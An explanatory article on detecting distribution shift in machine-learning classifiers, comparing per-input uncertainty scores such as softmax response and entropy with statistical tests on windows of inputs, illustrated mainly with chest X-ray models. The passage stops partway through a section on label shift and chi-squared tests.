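# Detecting distribution shift: uncertainty scores for single inputs and tests on windows of inputs

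## The two questions a monitor can ask

Distribution shift is a change in a machine-learning model's inputs relative to the data its developers used to build it. A classifier, which assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, learns from examples with known answers (labels), and the accuracy its developers measured holds only for similar inputs. Once the model is in use, the inputs can change, for example because of new scanners, different patients or a disease becoming more common. Labels for the new inputs often come late or never, so the people who run the model cannot simply recompute its accuracy and have to rely on its inputs and outputs. Some detection methods compute an uncertainty score for each input and flag the uncertain ones. Others test whether a group of recent inputs still resembles the original data.

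### A pneumonia model in another hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a neural network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, then tested it on new X-rays from Mount Sinai and on X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. The AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it, was 0.802 on the Mount Sinai X-rays and 0.717 on the NIH X-rays. Pneumonia labels were far more common at Mount Sinai (34.2% of X-rays, against 1.2% at NIH), and its patients were older (63 years on average, against 47). The images also differed enough that another network, trained to identify the hospital system from the X-ray alone, was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from each.

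They could see the drop because they had labels from both places. A hospital that installs such a model may have no labels, or may stop getting them. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* points out that the usual discrepancy audits are no longer available once software reports films without a radiologist, and proposes that radiologists keep reading a random selection of the films.

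Without labels, an engineer at the second hospital can still ask two questions. The per-input question is whether the film now on the screen is unusual, or likely to be misclassified. The window question is whether the last *k* inputs, here a few hundred films, still come from the distribution the developers built the model for.

Monitoring a single input involves two related but separate problems, which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) describe in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. One is predicting whether the classifier will get the example wrong, and the other is predicting whether the example comes from a different distribution than the training data. They used the largest class probability the model outputs (softmax response) for both. Predictive entropy, which measures how spread out those probabilities are, can also be used for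 both. However, an X-ray film with a faint, ambiguous shadow should get a low confidence even if it is similar to the training data, and a film of a kind absent from the training data may still get a high one. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that methods based on uncertainty wrongly equate high uncertainty with being out of distribution, and that the resulting errors are irreducible.

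*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) distinguishes the per-input question from the window question. It notes that with a single test example, detecting shift reduces to anomaly detection, and that its own window tests, which compare whole distributions, cannot determine whether any given input is in or out of distribution.

The hospital's next step depends on which question it asked. A bad per-input score concerns one patient, so the sensible response is for the model to abstain and a radiologist to read the film. An alarm on a window is a reason to look into the scanner settings, the referral pattern or the season, but not to distrust any particular film in the window. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* recommends that after an alarm the hospital investigate the root cause before deciding whether to correct anything. The correction may range from simply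 retraining on fresh data to redesigning the model when new classes emerge (Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2023, *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*).

### Distributions, samples and two kinds of shift

Here *x* is an input and *y* is its class. *P* is the original distribution, which the training and validation data come from, and *Q* is the distribution of the inputs in use. A distribution shift means that *Q* differs from *P*. We observe only samples from *P* and *Q*. The reference sample is a set of *m* inputs known to come from *P*, and the window is a group of *k* recent inputs from *Q*. Neither needs labels. The reference sample should exclude the model's training inputs, because a network is usually more confident on those than on new ones, and a test on its outputs would detect that difference as a shift. Some papers call the reference sample the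 "source" or "detection-training set", and the window the "target sample" or "batch".

The joint distribution of inputs and classes factors in two ways,

$$p(x,y) = p(y)\,p(x\mid y) = p(x)\,p(y\mid x),$$

and the two best-known kinds of shift each change one factor and keep the other.

Under label shift, the class frequencies change but the distribution of inputs within each class does not, so $q(x,y) = q(y)\,p(x\mid y)$. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a clinic that trains a pneumonia predictor in August on data in which 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January the model predicts pneumonia for 5% of the last week's patients. If an outbreak is the cause, more patients are sick, but a sick patient's X-ray looks as it did in August, and any single January X-ray could have appeared in the training data.

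The probability of pneumonia given a particular film still changes with prevalence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a certain shadow appears on 90% of films with pneumonia and on 5% of films without it. A patient with the shadow then has a 1.8% probability of pneumonia at a prevalence of 0.1%, and a 49% probability at a prevalence of 5%. A model that still assumes August's prevalence will therefore tend to underestimate the probability of pneumonia in January, which is why Lipton and colleagues suspect that the true rate in their example is above 5%.

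In covariate shift, the opposite case, the mix of inputs changes but the chance of each class given the input does not, so $q(x,y) = q(x)\,p(y\mid x)$. The clinic might start to receive many more elderly patients, whose films look different on average, while the chance of pneumonia given any particular film stays the same. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) also counts a new scanner or imaging protocol as covariate shift. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) calls that case "acquisition shift" and reserves "population shift" for something close to covariate shift as defined here. The stricter usage is reasonable because a new scanner produces a different image of the same anatomy, and the chance of each class given a particular image may then change.

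(The formal definition of label shift in Roschewitz and colleagues holds $p(y\mid x)$ fixed, which the arithmetic of the shadow rules out. Their experiments resample the test images by label, and so do produce label shift in the sense of Lipton and colleagues.)

The right repair depends on the type of shift. According to Roschewitz and colleagues, a light recalibration of the model's outputs can often deal with a change in prevalence, whereas covariate shift calls for fine-tuning or more advanced adaptation. Recalibrating for label shift when the cause is covariate shift may badly degrade the model's calibration. Real cases also mix the two. Prevalence changed greatly between Mount Sinai and the NIH, but that alone cannot explain the fall in AUC. The AUC compares films with pneumonia to films without it, so it depends only on $p(x\mid y)$, and pure label shift would have left it near 0.802.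 Something else about the films or their labels also changed. Zech and colleagues used a different text-reading program to produce the labels at each hospital.

### How a hypothesis test works

The window question has a yes-or-no answer, and the standard statistical procedure for it is a hypothesis test. The analyst starts with the null hypothesis that *P* = *Q* and looks for evidence against it using a test statistic, a number computed from the data that tends to grow as *Q* moves away from *P*. In the clinic example from Lipton and colleagues, this could be the number of films in the window for which the model predicts pneumonia. The p-value is the probability of getting a statistic at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true.

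If the films are independent and the August rate of positive predictions is exactly 0.1%, a window of 200 films contains 0.2 positive predictions on average when there is no shift. One positive prediction gives a p-value of 18%, and two give a p-value of 1.7%. Before looking at the data, the analyst fixes a significance level, conventionally 5%, and raises an alarm when the p-value falls below it. In this case, two or more positive predictions raise an alarm.

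Two error rates describe the rule. The false alarm rate, or type I error, is how often it raises an alarm when nothing has shifted. The significance level caps it at 5%, and here it is only 1.7%, because positive predictions come in whole numbers. Power is how often the rule raises an alarm when a given shift is present, and it depends on the size of the shift and on *k*. The same calculation for three window sizes gives:

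| Window size *k* | Positives needed for an alarm | False alarm rate | Power if the rate rises to 0.5% | Power if the rate rises to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 2.0% | 9.5% | 64% |
| 200 | 2 | 1.7% | 26% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1.9% | 74% | over 99.9% |

A test on a window of 200 inputs would miss a fivefold rise in positive predictions about three times in four. A nonsignificant result is therefore weak evidence that *P* = *Q*, unless the test is known to have enough power to detect the shifts that matter. The p-value is also easy to misread. A p-value of 1.7% is the chance of seeing data at least this extreme if there was no shift, not the chance that there was no shift.

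In practice the rate under *P* is not known exactly either, so the procedure becomes a two-sample test that compares a reference sample with a window. Where no formula gives the p-value, a permutation test computes it by repeatedly shuffling the data. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) pooled 200 reference X-rays with a window of 200, then split the 400 at random into two groups of 200 and recomputed the statistic, repeating this 999 times. If the null hypothesis is true, the real split into reference sample and window is equivalent to another random split. If *b* of the random splits give a statistic at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (1 + *b*)/(1 + 999), which cannot fall below 0.001.

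Researchers check a detector's error rates by simulation. In *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) estimated the false alarm rate by running their tests repeatedly on pairs of samples both from the original distribution, and the power by running them repeatedly on pairs in which one sample came from a shifted distribution.

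Rejecting the null hypothesis shows only that *P* and *Q* differ. Only some shifts are harmful, meaning that they lower the model's accuracy. Badea and colleagues distinguish a change that a test can detect from a change in what the classifier uses, and both from a loss of performance. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that a shift detected by their own tests need not lead to poor performance, and that an alarm should prompt an investigation.

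### Scoring a detector

Power at a 5% significance level describes a detector at one threshold. To compare detectors across all thresholds, most papers report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. It is the quantity that Zech and colleagues called AUC, with shifted and unshifted cases in place of sick and healthy patients. If *S* is a score that should be high for shifted cases,

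$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(S_{\text{shifted}} > S_{\text{unshifted}})$$

for one random case of each kind, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect; many papers write these as 50 and 100.

A companion measure is the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate. It is the share of negative cases that the detector wrongly labels positive when the threshold is set so that it correctly labels 95% of positive cases. Its meaning depends on which class a paper treats as positive. Bar-Shalom and colleagues treat unshifted windows as the positives, so 95% of unshifted windows pass as normal and the false alarm rate is 5%. Their "false positives" are shifted windows that also pass as normal. These are missed shifts, so subtracting their share from 100% gives the power. In a paper that treats shifted cases as the positives, the measure is instead the false alarm rate at a threshold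 that catches 95% of shifts. Hendrycks and Gimpel note that the AUROC is the same whichever class is positive, provided that the score's sign is reversed when the classes are swapped.

The "case" in an AUROC may be a single input or a whole window. Hendrycks and Gimpel used softmax response to tell photographs of scenes from the small object images on which they had trained a classifier, and report an AUROC of 95. Bar-Shalom and colleagues applied the same score to every image in windows of ten, compared the average with that of a reference sample, and got an AUROC of 56 with ResNet50, a standard image classifier. The first result is for single images from a plainly different collection, while the second is for windows and is averaged over a range of shifts that includes small rotations and slight adversarial changes. The lower figure is therefore not evidence that grouping the inputs made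 detection worse.

Even within one experiment, the window size can change the AUROC substantially. Using the same entropy score on the same ResNet50 model, Bar-Shalom and colleagues report an AUROC of 64 with windows of 10 inputs and 90 with windows of 1,000. An AUROC over windows therefore means little without the window size *k*.

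## Uncertainty scores for a single input

### Softmax response and predictive entropy

For each input *x*, a classifier with *K* classes computes one number per class, the logit $z_c(x)$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_c(x)=\frac{e^{z_c(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{z_j(x)}}.$$

Softmax response (SR) and predictive entropy each reduce these *K* probabilities to a single number:

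$$\text{SR}(x)=\max_c\, p_c(x),\qquad H(x)=-\sum_{c=1}^{K}p_c(x)\ln p_c(x).$$

SR is close to 1 when nearly all the probability falls on one class, and it drops to 1/*K* when all classes are equally likely. Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability, and it rises to ln *K* when all classes are equally likely. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. A class with probability zero adds nothing to the sum.

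Suppose a three-class model outputs (0.70, 0.15, 0.15) for one X-ray and (0.70, 0.30, 0) for another. SR is 0.70 for both, but entropy is 0.82 nats for the first and 0.61 for the second, out of a possible 1.10, because entropy also depends on how the other two classes share the remaining 0.30. With only two classes, the largest probability determines the other, so SR and entropy rank all inputs in the same order and have the same AUROC.

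A model that generates text has no fixed list of classes for a whole answer, so its users must choose what to take the entropy over. One option is to apply the formula above to the probabilities the model outputs at each step for the next token (a word or part of a word). This entropy can be high merely because the same answer has several natural wordings. Another option is semantic entropy, which users compute by sampling several answers, grouping those that mean the same thing and taking the entropy over the groups. If ten sampled answers about Australia's capital all differ in wording, but eight mean Canberra and two mean Sydney, the entropy is 2.30 nats over wordings and 0.50 nats over meanings.

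### Disagreement within an ensemble

Engineers sometimes train several networks on the same task and average their probabilities. If member *m* of an ensemble of *M* networks outputs $p^{(m)}$ and the average is $\bar p$, the predictive entropy splits into two terms:

$$H(\bar p)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}H\big(p^{(m)}\big)+I.$$

The sum is the average entropy of the members. *I* is the mutual information between the predicted class and the choice of member, which is zero when all members output the same probabilities and grows as they disagree more. If two members output (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), their average is (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of 0.693 nats. Each member alone has an entropy of 0.325, so *I* is 0.368. Two members that both output (0.5, 0.5) would have the same total entropy of 0.693, but *I* would be zero.

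The average entropy is often interpreted as ambiguity in the data (aleatoric uncertainty), and the disagreement as a lack of data to choose between models (epistemic uncertainty). Training several networks takes a lot of compute, so *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) obtains the disagreement from one network by running it 20 times on each input, with a different random part of its last hidden layer switched off each time.

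Li and colleagues object to using disagreement to find unfamiliar inputs. The members are expected to agree near the training data and diverge away from it, but Li and colleagues argue that they also converge as the training set grows. With unlimited data, the disagreement would vanish everywhere, even on inputs from other distributions. To illustrate this, they put a Bayesian last layer, which averages over many plausible weight settings, on top of a fixed network and trained it to recognise airplanes, dogs and trucks. Detection got worse as they added training data and approached that of an ordinary single model. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) does use mutual information to detect unfamiliar inputs, but it compares scores on particular shifts and does not claim that such scores are reliable in general.

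### From a score to a decision

To act on a score, an operator needs a threshold. Operators usually compute the score on a reference sample and set the threshold so that a small share of those inputs, often 5%, falls on the uncertain side. *Compact Circulant Layers with Spectral Priors* (2026), for example, uses negative entropy as the score and sets the threshold at the fifth percentile on normal images. When a new input falls on the uncertain side, the system flags it, or the model abstains and a person decides. A stricter threshold lowers coverage, the share of inputs on which the model does not abstain, and some selective prediction methods choose the threshold so that coverage has a statistical guarantee.

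Comparing a single input's uncertainty score with a threshold is a hypothesis test on a sample of one, and recent papers describe it that way. In *TSRE* (Gao, He and colleagues, 2025), the null hypothesis is that the input comes from the original distribution *P*, and the score is the test statistic. The test rejects the null hypothesis when the score falls below a threshold chosen to accept, for example, 95% of normal data. If *b* of *m* reference inputs are at least as uncertain as the new one, the p-value is (1 + *b*)/(1 + *m*), as in a permutation test.

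The 5% false alarm rate is itself an estimate. With 200 reference inputs and the threshold set at the tenth most uncertain, the true rate will usually be between 2.4% and 8.5%. With 10,000 reference inputs, the range narrows to about 4.6% to 5.4%. *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling* (2026) criticises the detection literature for studying the model's uncertainty but never the detector's, although any decision rule set from a finite sample is uncertain.

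Some shifts can leave a score's distribution unchanged, and a larger reference sample does not help detect them. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier proof that for almost any single-number score, some shifted distribution *Q* gives the score exactly the same distribution as *P* does. The construction only requires that different inputs share a score. Suppose that at every value of SR, half of a hospital's films come from men and half from women. If the hospital stops seeing men and the films of women keep their mix of scores, the distribution of SR stays the same. A test based on SR then raises alarms only at its false alarm rate, whatever the threshold.

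Jaziri and colleagues extend the proof to show that two shifts can differ from *P* and from each other yet produce identical scores. They also tested several detectors on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The detectors separated normal images well from flipped images, butterflies, handwritten digits and adversarial images (images with small changes designed to fool the classifier). However, the scores for the different shifts overlapped heavily, and accuracy fell markedly when the task was to identify an image's shift from its score. A flag therefore gives little guidance on whether to clean the input, discard it or retrain the model.

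### Three meanings of an uncertain prediction

An uncertain prediction may indicate a likely error, an unfamiliar input, or an ambiguous input. Hendrycks and Gimpel treat the first two as separate problems. All three can occur together or separately. If chest X-rays with a certain faint shadow show pneumonia 60% of the time, even a perfect model will be wrong on 40% of them, however familiar the shadow is. A cartoon of a cat is unlike a photograph of one, but a classifier may still label it correctly. A classifier that only distinguishes cats from dogs will always mislabel an airplane. Networks also mislabel some clear, familiar images that they learned badly.

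*Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (2026), a study of automatic sleep scoring, tests entropy separately on each target. It uses the entropy of short segments to find those on which human raters disagreed and those with recording artifacts. It averages entropy over each recording to find recordings from five cohorts held out of training. It also rejects the most uncertain segments first and measures accuracy on the rest.

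Ambiguous images make it harder to use uncertainty to detect images from outside the training distribution. Many images in ImageNet, a large photo collection with 1,000 classes, contain objects from more than one class. Li and colleagues found that classifiers were much more uncertain on these images than on other ImageNet images, although both come from the same distribution. Uncertainty scores had a single-image AUROC of only about 0.6 for distinguishing these ambiguous images from images of classes outside the 1,000.

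Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, measured how much detectors confuse misclassified images with out-of-distribution ones. They ran 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet50, all trained on ImageNet but with different training methods. For each detector they computed one AUROC for telling correct from incorrect predictions, one for telling out-of-distribution images from correctly classified ImageNet images, and one for telling them from misclassified ImageNet images. The table gives these AUROCs in percent, over single images, for SR, KNN and GRAM. KNN is the distance from the input's features (the activations in the network's last hidden layer) to the nearest training features. GRAM compares correlations between activations in several layers with those seen in training.

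| Score | Correct vs. incorrect predictions | Out-of-distribution vs. correctly classified images | Out-of-distribution vs. misclassified images |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR | 84.75 | 90.72 | 67.70 |
| KNN | 63.15 | 89.13 | 83.96 |
| GRAM | 50.03 | 89.67 | 89.66 |

SR is the best of the three at finding errors, but the worst at separating foreign images from ordinary ones that the model got wrong. GRAM is no better than chance at finding errors, but it detects foreign images equally well in both comparisons. SR would therefore be better for deciding which predictions to distrust, and GRAM for finding new kinds of input.

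One remedy is to combine two scores. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) first compare one score with a threshold to decide whether the input is in distribution. If it passes, they compare a second score, typically SR, with its own threshold to decide whether to trust the label. On OpenOOD, a standard benchmark for out-of-distribution detection, this was more reliable than using a single score. The gain was notable when the foreign images were very different from the training data, but marginal when they resembled it.

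### Why networks are confident on unfamiliar inputs

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Logits of (9, 3, 3) and (−3, −9, −9) both give an SR of 0.995, even though the second set is low for every class. Some methods try to keep the information that softmax discards. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), which works with plant diseases, replaces the softmax with a separate yes-or-no output for each class, so that a low probability for one class no longer pushes up the others. Energy scores use the logarithm of the sum of $e^{z_c}$, which is about 9 for the first set of logits and −3 for the second. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that energy scores separate normal and foreign inputs better in some settings, but still need calibration on representative data.

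The exponential function also exaggerates differences between logits. Doubling the logits (2, 0, 0) to (4, 0, 0) raises SR from 0.79 to 0.96. This matters far from the training data because many networks are built from ReLUs, units that pass positive values unchanged and set negative ones to zero. As an input moves away in a fixed direction, the logits of such a network eventually become linear functions of the distance. The gaps between them then usually keep growing, so SR approaches 1 where the network had no training examples.

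For realistic images, the more important cause is probably which features the network learned. Li and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish automobiles from trucks and then showed it dogs. It labelled the dogs as trucks, with high confidence that overlapped entirely with its confidence on real trucks. The network had only needed to learn features that separate trucks from automobiles, and on those features the dogs resembled trucks. No threshold on SR or entropy can separate two groups whose scores have the same distribution. *Noise reduction in BERT NER models for clinical entity extraction* (2026) cites earlier work by Pearce and colleagues, which also found that overlap in the final layer matters more than extreme confidence far from the data.

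Softmax also sometimes saturates numerically, so the largest probability comes out as exactly 1.0 for some normal and some foreign inputs, and SR cannot rank them.

Averaging over an ensemble reduces overconfidence but does not eliminate it. *From Approximation to Emergence* reports that ensembles often have better-calibrated probabilities under moderate shift, but can still make wrong predictions with high confidence when the inputs belong to new classes.

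### How well the scores work

Hendrycks and Gimpel already knew that SR is a poor estimate of the probability of being right. Their classifier for handwritten digits had an average confidence of 86% on the digits it got wrong and 91% on random noise. But its confidence on real digits was usually even higher, so SR could separate noise from digits, with an AUROC of 90. SR detected errors with an AUROC of 97 on the digits, 93 on CIFAR-10 and 87 on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. SR is thus more useful for ranking inputs than as a probability. It was worse at detecting foreign inputs that were close to the training data. For a program that labels parts of speech in newspaper text, the AUROC for detecting words from blogs was 61.

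*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and describes SR as a baseline that was still not trivial to beat.

Choosing entropy instead of SR seems to matter little, at least with few classes. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried the divergence of the model's probabilities from a uniform distribution, and its results were highly correlated with those of SR. This divergence equals ln *K* minus the entropy, so it gives the same ranking as entropy. *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) compares entropy and SR for networks trained on CIFAR-10. With standard training, their AUROCs were 86.2 and 86.1 for detecting CIFAR-100 images, and 88.4 and 88.2 for detecting photographs of house numbers. The random start of training mattered much more. The entropy result for house numbers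 had a standard deviation of 3.4 points between runs, because some of the networks were highly confident on the digits.

Results on larger models are less encouraging. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet, including some with extensive pre-training, on three collections of foreign images. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ImageNet images, SR also accepted 66.5% of the foreign ones on average, and the other scores based on the model's output, including entropy, accepted more than 60%. If 10 of every 1,000 images are foreign, an operator using SR at this threshold gets about 50 false flags and catches about 3 of the 10. The same problem occurs with text. When a language model was trained on text from many genres to judge whether one sentence follows from another, SR and entropy both accepted about 96% of sentence pairs from a dataset built on image captions.

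In the comparison by Krumpl and colleagues, SR was among the lower-ranked of the 21 detectors, but no detector was best for every model. The kind of foreign data explained 34% of the variation in AUROC, and the particular pairing of model and detector explained another 21%. Across all detectors, AUROC rose with model accuracy up to the level of the original ResNet50 (76%), then declined slightly among models with more elaborate training. A score that worked on one version of a model therefore needs testing again after retraining, even if the new version is more accurate.

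The hardest recent test uses ImageNet's own labelling errors. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) started from 2,597 validation images that a careful relabelling had placed in none of the 1,000 classes. It kept the 655 that annotators could firmly identify as something outside those classes, such as a Denison barb (a small fish) originally labelled "electric ray". These images were collected in the same way as the normal ones, so a detector cannot exploit differences in photographic style. With the threshold set to accept 95% of normal images, even the best combination of standard classifier and detector accepted 64.4% of the foreign ones. SR was one of the 21 detectors tested, so it accepted at least that share. The set is probably harder than most real streams, because it contains only images that had already misled human labellers.

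Li and colleagues also estimated how much error would remain even with the best possible score. They trained a separate linear classifier on the features of both normal and foreign images, which a real monitor could not do. With the largest network they tried, the classifier's AUROC for separating ImageNet images from images of similar but new classes was still more than 5 points below perfect. This limit applies to linear methods on the last hidden layer, but not to methods such as GRAM that also use earlier layers. Existing detectors scored well below the limit, and much of the gap came from not knowing in advance which features would distinguish the foreign images.

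*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) largely supports the argument that such errors are irreducible, but shows that some apparent failures come from mistakes in the benchmark. One widely used benchmark had included a class from the training data among the images meant to be out-of-distribution. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911.

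## What a window shows that one input cannot, and the reverse

### The limit on any test

Better scores can improve the detection of single inputs only up to a limit, which depends on how much *P* and *Q* overlap. The usual measure is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that *P* and *Q* assign to the same set of inputs:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\sup_A |P(A)-Q(A)|.$$

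It is 0 if *P* and *Q* are identical and 1 if they never produce the same inputs. Any test on one input raises an alarm for some set *A* of inputs. Its false alarm rate (FPR) is *P*(*A*) and its true positive rate (TPR) is *Q*(*A*), so

$$\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}=Q(A)-P(A)\le \mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

The more general version in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) also covers tests that raise an alarm with some probability between 0 and 1.

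The same argument applies to a window of *k* independent inputs, but the limit becomes $\mathrm{TV}(P^k,Q^k)$, the distance between the distributions of complete windows. This distance cannot fall as *k* grows, because a test can ignore the extra inputs, and it approaches 1 whenever *P* and *Q* differ. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues use this argument in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) to defend the detection of machine-written text. A single social media post may be impossible to classify, but an account usually has many posts that can be tested together.

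How fast the limit rises depends on the kind of shift. Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions*, compare the two probabilities of each possible input *x*:

$$u(x)=\frac{p(x)-q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}.$$

This is near 0 if *x* is about equally likely under *P* and *Q*, and it is 1 or −1 if only one of them can produce *x*. They prove that, up to a constant factor,

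$$\mathrm{TV}(P^k,Q^k)\approx\min\Big\{1,\ \mathbb{E}\sqrt{u(x_1)^2+\dots+u(x_k)^2}\Big\},$$

where each input in the average comes from *P* or *Q* with equal chance. If every input has a small *u*, the square root grows in proportion to √*k*. If *u* is almost always negligible but occasionally close to 1, what matters is whether the window contains one of the telling inputs, and the chance of that at first grows in proportion to *k*. Up to constants, these are the slowest and fastest rates possible.

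Their proof also implies that the distance for a window of $k$ inputs is at least $1-e^{-k\,\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)^2/2}$. If the distance for one input is 0.1, a window of 461 inputs guarantees a distance of at least 0.9. These results describe the best possible test, which uses exact knowledge of both distributions. A hospital has only a reference sample from *P* and does not know *Q*, so its tests may perform much worse.

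### A small shift in every input

Suppose a hospital rescales its uncertainty score so that scores on films from *P* are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A fault in the X-ray machine then blurs every film slightly and raises every score by 0.25.

The blur is hard to detect from the score of a single film. The total variation distance between the scores of ordinary and blurred films is 0.10, and the AUROC for telling individual films apart is 0.57. A threshold that flags 5% of ordinary films flags 8% of blurred ones. The total variation distance limits the gap between these two rates to 10 percentage points. To reach that limit, the hospital would have to flag every film with a score above 0.125, which is 55% of blurred films but also 45% of ordinary ones.

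The mean of 100 independent scores has a standard deviation of 0.1, so the same shift amounts to 2.5 standard deviations. At a 5% false alarm rate, the hospital raises an alarm when the mean exceeds 0.164, and the test has 80% power. The AUROC over windows is 0.96, and the total variation distance is 0.79. No other test on these scores has more power at the same false alarm rate.

Chakraborty and colleagues derive an upper limit on the AUROC, ½ + TV − TV²/2. The best possible detector does not always reach this limit, although they argue that it does. In this example the limit is 0.59 for one film and 0.98 for a window, slightly above the best detector's 0.57 and 0.96.

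An alarm based on the largest score in the window works much less well. The largest score is above 3.28 in 5% of ordinary windows of 100 films and in 11% of windows after the shift. It comes from a single film, so the test makes little use of the small changes in the other 99.

The power is 80% only if the hospital knows the average under *P* exactly. If it estimates that average from a reference sample, power drops to 77% with 1,000 reference films and 55% with 100. Correlation between films is a more serious problem. If every pair of scores in the window has a correlation of 0.05, perhaps because the films share a technician or a ward, the mean of an unshifted window exceeds 0.164 about 25% of the time, instead of 5%.

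### A large shift in a few inputs

Now suppose the machine works normally, but one film in every 100 is badly exposed and its score rises by 5. The window's mean rises by only 0.05, half the mean's standard deviation, and the test on the mean has 13% power. A test on the largest score has 96% power, because a score near 5 stands out from 99 ordinary ones.

Larger windows give a test on the mean score more power in both examples, but they add little power to a test on the largest score when the shift is small and widespread. The table gives power at a 5% false alarm rate. In the second example, exactly 1% of the films are badly exposed.

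| Window size *k* | Every score up by 0.25: mean | Every score up by 0.25: largest | 1% of scores up by 5: mean | 1% of scores up by 5: largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80% | 11% | 13% | 96% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 13% | 47% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 15% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If bad exposures instead occur at random, with a 1% chance for each film, 37% of windows of 100 contain none. The power of a test on the largest score falls to 64%, and no test could do much better. The total variation distance grows about 60-fold, from 0.0099 for one film to about 0.6 for a window of 100. In the blurring example it grew only eightfold, from 0.10 to 0.79. Chakraborty and colleagues give the required number of samples as proportional to 1/TV², which would be about 10,000 films here. That many is always enough, up to a constant, but detecting rare, strong anomalies takes far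 fewer.

A single-input detector can be useful against bad exposures even though the distance between the old and new streams is only 0.0099. That distance is small because 99% of the films in the new stream are ordinary. Between ordinary films and badly exposed ones, the distance is 0.99. A per-input threshold of 3.28 catches 96% of the bad films and flags about one ordinary film in 2,000. It catches them while there is still time for a radiologist to read the film, whereas a hospital that takes 20 films a day needs five days to fill a window of 100.

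Rabanser and colleagues saw a similar pattern with images. With windows of 100 images, their best test detected 64% of shifts that affected every image, but 25% of those that affected a tenth of the images. They suggest that outlier detection may work better when a shift affects only a small share of the images.

An operator who does not know which kind of shift to expect can run both tests, each with a false alarm rate of 2.5%. This reduces power only slightly. With windows of 100, power is still at least 70% against the small widespread shift and 93% against the single bad film.

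Some shifts are too rare to move the mean and too weak to stand out individually. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, study a statistic for them that builds on an idea of the statistician John Tukey. In Tukey's story, a young researcher runs 250 tests and is pleased that 11 are significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Higher criticism turns each score into a p-value and compares the fraction $F_\alpha$ of p-values below a level α with α itself:

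$$\mathrm{HC}=\max_{0<\alpha\le 1/2}\ \frac{\sqrt{k}\,(F_\alpha-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}}.$$

For Tukey's researcher, the expression at α = 0.05 is −0.43, which is no evidence of a real effect. Taking the maximum over α means the operator does not need to know in advance how many inputs have shifted or by how much.

Donoho and Jin show that for moderate shifts in a very large window of *k* inputs, the mean fails when fewer than about √*k* inputs have shifted. The largest score does as well as any test when fewer than about $k^{1/4}$ have. Higher criticism has the advantage between those numbers, or from roughly 10 to 100 shifted inputs in a window of 10,000. In a simulation from Donoho and Jin's *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2015), 1,000 of a million scores moved by 2 standard deviations, and higher criticism clearly separated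 shifted samples from unshifted ones. By the arithmetic used above, the mean would have 64% power and the largest score 39%.

In that simulation, scores around 4, twice the size of the shift, are the most informative. Out of a million scores, about 32 ordinary ones exceed 4 by chance, and the shifted inputs add about 23, an excess of four standard deviations. However, Donoho and Jin warn that the sample needed can become enormous near the limit of what is detectable. For windows of a few hundred inputs, the mean and the largest score together are probably a reasonable substitute.

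### A change in the mix of ordinary inputs

Suppose a classifier finds its two classes equally easy, so its confidence scores have the same distribution in both. The classes were equally common when the developers built it, but after a pure label shift, 80% of inputs belong to class A and 20% to class B.

The distribution of confidence scores stays exactly the same, so, as in the result that Jaziri and colleagues extend, no statistic that uses only these scores can detect the shift, however large the window.

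The predicted classes do change. If the classifier makes no mistakes, a typical window of 100 has 80 predictions of class A and 20 of class B, where the hospital expected 50 of each. The chi-squared statistic adds up the squared differences between observed and expected counts, each divided by the expected count:

$$\frac{(80-50)^2}{50}+\frac{(20-50)^2}{50}=36.$$

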